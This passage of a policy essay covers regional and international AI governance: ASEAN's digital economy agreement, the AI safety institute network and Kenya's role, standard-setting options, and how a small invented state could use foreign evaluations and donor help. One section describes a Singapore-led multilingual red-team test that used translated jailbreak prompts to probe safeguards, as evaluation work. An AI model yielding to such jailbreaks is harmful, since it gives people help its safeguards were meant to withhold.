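The available descriptions suggest the AI provisions are weak. ASEAN's (2023) negotiating mandate includes AI only under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aims to have regulators work together on standards. When the talks ended in May, ASEAN (2026) listed AI as one example of an emerging technology, between competition policy and the mobility of skilled workers. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, writes that the provisions set up cooperation and the sharing of best practice but "lack binding obligations". JETRO seems to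 have written this before the final text existed, so the signed version could be stronger.

DEFA can therefore be binding as a whole and still require almost nothing on AI. None of the official descriptions mentions testing frontier models, reporting incidents or auditing developers. A member that did none of these things would probably still comply fully.

DEFA also covers source code protection, according to *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026). In other trade agreements, such clauses stop governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling in their country, often with exceptions for regulators. If DEFA's exceptions are narrow, a developer might cite the clause to refuse Indonesian or Vietnamese inspectors access to its code.

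DEFA's most useful feature for frontier safety may be that it lets members that are ready start a project together and others join later. For example, Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute, could agree with Malaysia to exchange test results, and Laos could join once it had staff who could interpret them. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital payments and electronic trade documents as likely early projects, so AI safety would have to come later.

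### A seat for the government, no text for the public

Every member government had a seat in the negotiations over ASEAN's digital economy pact. Most of them have no seat of their own at FATF and had none when the EU wrote its AI Act. The public had less access to the negotiations than governments did. Liang (2026) reported in September, in *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact*, that civil society groups had asked ASEAN to release the text and protect governments' freedom to regulate.

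The signing brought sharper complaints. *Labor groups slam lack of transparency of DEFA signing* (Damicog, 2026) quotes the Philippine union federation Sentro, which called the signing "a serious failure of democratic accountability". Sentro wants the Philippine Senate to vote on the agreement and independent experts to assess its effects on workers, consumers and local technology. Trade negotiators usually keep drafts private so that they can make concessions without a public fight over each one. That defence is much weaker after the signing because the negotiators have no more concessions to make.

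### Are regional groups really faster?

*The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the case for regional rules. According to a Chinese summary on the website Huxiu, global summits have produced communiqués that bind nobody, while the EU, with fewer members and closer views, produced a binding AI law within a few years. Regional groups can also make a rule a condition of market access, so a state that ignores it loses trade. The Singapore–Australia digital economy agreement already lists AI as an area of cooperation alongside binding terms on data flows, and negotiators could extend those terms to AI.

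Regional rules can also address local problems. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot Grok because people had used it to make deepfakes. Diplomatic Courier argues for regional governance, noting that years of global talks have produced principles but little agreement on enforceable rules.

DEFA gives this argument only modest support. Members began negotiating in September 2023 and signed 38 months later. By then, at the rate Ho and colleagues cite, the cost of training a comparable model would have fallen by about 97%. Members also reached agreement partly by asking little of each other on AI. The EU has a common parliament, a court and an executive that can fine companies, so it is also a poor guide to what ASEAN can do.

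ASEAN members' starting points also differ widely. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, from the Jakarta research institute ERIA, counted only six members with explicit AI strategies. According to another Lowy Institute article, ASEAN's voluntary approach has let each country regulate AI in its own way, "albeit at a cost". The Grok bans were national decisions and needed no regional agreement.

The usual objection to regional rules is that they fragment the market. The Lowy article accepts that different standards could burden developers who work across borders, and that one large economy could dominate its region. It suggests shared technical benchmarks, built on texts such as the OECD's AI principles. For frontier safety, the shortage of qualified testers is probably a bigger problem than the extra paperwork for rich developers. Few people in the world can test whether a model helps with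 a biological weapon, and five regions that each demanded their own test would compete for the same specialists. Regions therefore have good reason to share the hardest tests, even if they set their own rules on deepfakes and elections.

### Kenya in the institutes' network

Governments that do have such specialists mostly employ them in AI safety institutes. Ten members founded a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. That December the network did the same and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

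Kenya was the only African founding member and the only one without a rich economy. It joined without an institute of its own, so unlike Britain, it could not offer a team able to examine a frontier model before release. But a 2025 joint test led by Singapore's institute shows that members can contribute in other ways.

The testers checked whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the language reviewed them.

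The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated judge's agreement with the human reviewers also varied. The participants concluded that such tests need clearer instructions for reviewers and translations that fit the local culture.

An invented example shows why the human reviewers matter. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in Swahili, 30 of them harmful, and the automated judge misclassifies 10% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 27 of the 30 harmful answers and 97 harmless ones. Without a Swahili speaker to read the 124 flagged answers, the testers would report about four times as many harmful answers as there were. If the judge were weaker in Swahili than in English, they would not know how large the error was. Kenya can supply Swahili-speaking reviewers more easily than Britain or Japan can.

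In return, Kenyan officials learn how to run a test and get evidence about models that Kenyans use. This could help if Kenya passes its draft AI bill and has to accredit auditors. But the exercise did not cover biological weapons or loss of human control, and anyone could download the two models it tested. Taking part did not give Kenya early access to a closed model such as Mythos 5, and the network cannot make a developer provide it.

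### Three groups that could write the standards

A network of institutes that test models together could also write the standards for testing them. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares three ways the institutes could do this, rating each on responsiveness (whether standards keep up with the technology), legitimacy (whether enough countries and other groups take part for people to trust the result) and technical expertise.

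| Who writes the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | A suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: ten rich democracies and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The AI committee of two global standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Common terms, and standards that let systems work together |

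The global committee gives every member country an equal vote. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 26 observers, including countries without safety institutes, such as Rwanda and the Philippines. But its members are general standards organisations that know less about AI than the institutes do, and they typically revise a standard every five years. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, training costs would fall about 300-fold between revisions. Most of the finished standards are also behind a paywall, which is inconvenient for small ministries that are supposed to apply them.

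In Fort's analysis, wider membership does not make standard-setting less feasible. Of the three options, the global committee seems the easiest to use, because it already exists and had published 31 AI standards by August 2024, with 35 more under way. Most institutes in the Seoul group would need a new mandate and more staff, and the American-Chinese option would need strong political backing. A more inclusive body works more slowly and has less expertise, but Fort suggests that the institutes could supply some of the missing expertise by advising their countries' delegations.

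Fort also expects other countries to copy the small group's standards, an "AISI effect" modelled on the Brussels effect. This effect depends on the institutes' reputation, so some of the copying would be emulation. Kenya belongs to the network, but it did not sign the Seoul Declaration and would have no vote in the small group.

The three arrangements can work together. The small group could draft a testing method quickly and submit it to the global committee, where more countries could amend it. An outside state would then vote only after richer states had settled most of the choices. It would do better to help draft the parts it knows more about than they do, as Kenya did with Swahili.

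### What a small ministry could use

Belmara, the invented user state, has an AI office with $2 million a year and perhaps a dozen staff. It cannot test frontier models itself, but four kinds of help would let it use work done elsewhere.

**Shared test results.** The repository planned under the Paris declaration could give Belmara's officials test results in a common format. To be useful, each result has to include the model version, the filters that were on and the languages the testers used. Officials would also need training to interpret the results, since a score of 80% on a test of dangerous knowledge means little without something to compare it to.

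**Incident alerts.** New York will require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, but the reports will go to New York's government, not Belmara's. If an AI agent is breaking into hospital systems, Belmara needs to hear within hours, with enough detail to disconnect the right software. An alert service would cost little because developers will already have written the reports. Belmara's main expense would be keeping an official on call at night.

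**Model legal texts.** A small parliament can save months by adapting a good draft. The Riyadh-based Digital Cooperation Organization's *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* (2026) offers states an "adaptable foundation" for digital trade rules. A similar text for frontier safety should have separate versions for hosts and users. Belmara needs powers to act on an alert and prosecute misuse, but it could leave out the licensing of data centres. Without separate versions, it might copy more than it can use, as some small countries did with Basel.

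**Recognition of foreign evaluations.** Belmara could accept tests by another country's institute, such as Britain's or Japan's, instead of running its own. Small medicines regulators already rely on the assessments of larger ones in this way. If a full evaluation cost $2 million and ten important models appeared each year, testing them all would cost Belmara $20 million, ten times its office's budget. If it recognised foreign tests and spent $50,000 checking each model in local languages and uses, it would pay $500,000.

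A serious weakness of recognition is that one mistake spreads to every state that relies on the test. If an institute misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time, Belmara will miss it just as often. Requiring two institutes to pass a model would cut that to 4% if their errors were independent, but institutes that share methods will tend to miss the same faults. Belmara would also depend on the institutes' access to models, which is not guaranteed even for Britain's institute. Belmara should therefore keep the right to withdraw recognition, and use it if an institute stops publishing its methods.

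### What comparable help in finance has cost

The IMF's help with money-laundering controls gives an idea of the cost. It came to about $6 million a year in all, and Al-Jarani puts it at about $200,000 a year per country. Since 2009, donor governments have paid for much of the IMF's work in this field through a trust fund, whose first phase lasted five years. Five years of help at the per-country rate would cost about $1 million.

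The effect of this help is harder to judge. Compliance with FATF's recommendations roughly doubled between 2012 and 2022, but countries were also under pressure from the lists, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the help. Uganda's quick return to the grey list shows how fragile such progress can be. A regulator still needs staff every year after the laws have been passed and the foreign advisers have left.

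Technical help with AI safety could be cheaper than help for bank supervisors in one respect, because a user state has no equivalent of hundreds of bank branches to inspect. But the training material would go out of date faster. Training on customer checks from 2015 is still mostly useful to a bank supervisor, while a course on testing the models of 2024 would already be of limited use to Belmara.

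### Who pays, and what they ask for

Donor governments are the obvious source of money. In early 2025 Australia's foreign ministry engaged a university institute to find out what the Pacific and South-East Asia needed for safe and responsible AI. UTS (2025) reports that its researchers consulted around 200 people worldwide and identified five priorities, including regulation, human rights and participation. Consulting people first is a good way to start, but the donor still decides which priorities to fund.

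Developers could pay instead. If frontier companies together sold $200 billion of AI services a year, a 0.01% levy would raise $20 million, or $200,000 for each of 100 states. This would be fairer than charging Belmara, since the companies earn the profits and create much of the risk. But the money should go through a fund the companies do not control, because a regulator trained by a developer may come to see that developer's methods as the only reasonable ones.

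Any donor may want something in return. By the test that Simmons and colleagues' work suggests, Belmara's choice remains fairly free if it can refuse without losing much. If it had to promise to pass an audit law to get the $200,000, it could refuse and lose a tenth of its office's budget, which would hurt but not badly. If incident alerts came with the same condition, refusing could leave a hospital exposed to an attack that other governments already knew about. Donors should therefore give alerts to every state, whatever its laws.

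Some conditions are necessary for the help to work. For example, Belmara has to name an official to receive confidential test results and protect them from leaks, or nobody will share the results. Demanding that Belmara copy the donor's whole AI law is unnecessary, particularly if the law concerns developers that Belmara doesn't have. The IMF made a similar mistake when it pressed francophone West Africa to adopt Basel II. Help with AI standards would be closer to real learning if Belmara could study the donor's rules, adopt two of them, reject the rest and still get the second year of funding.
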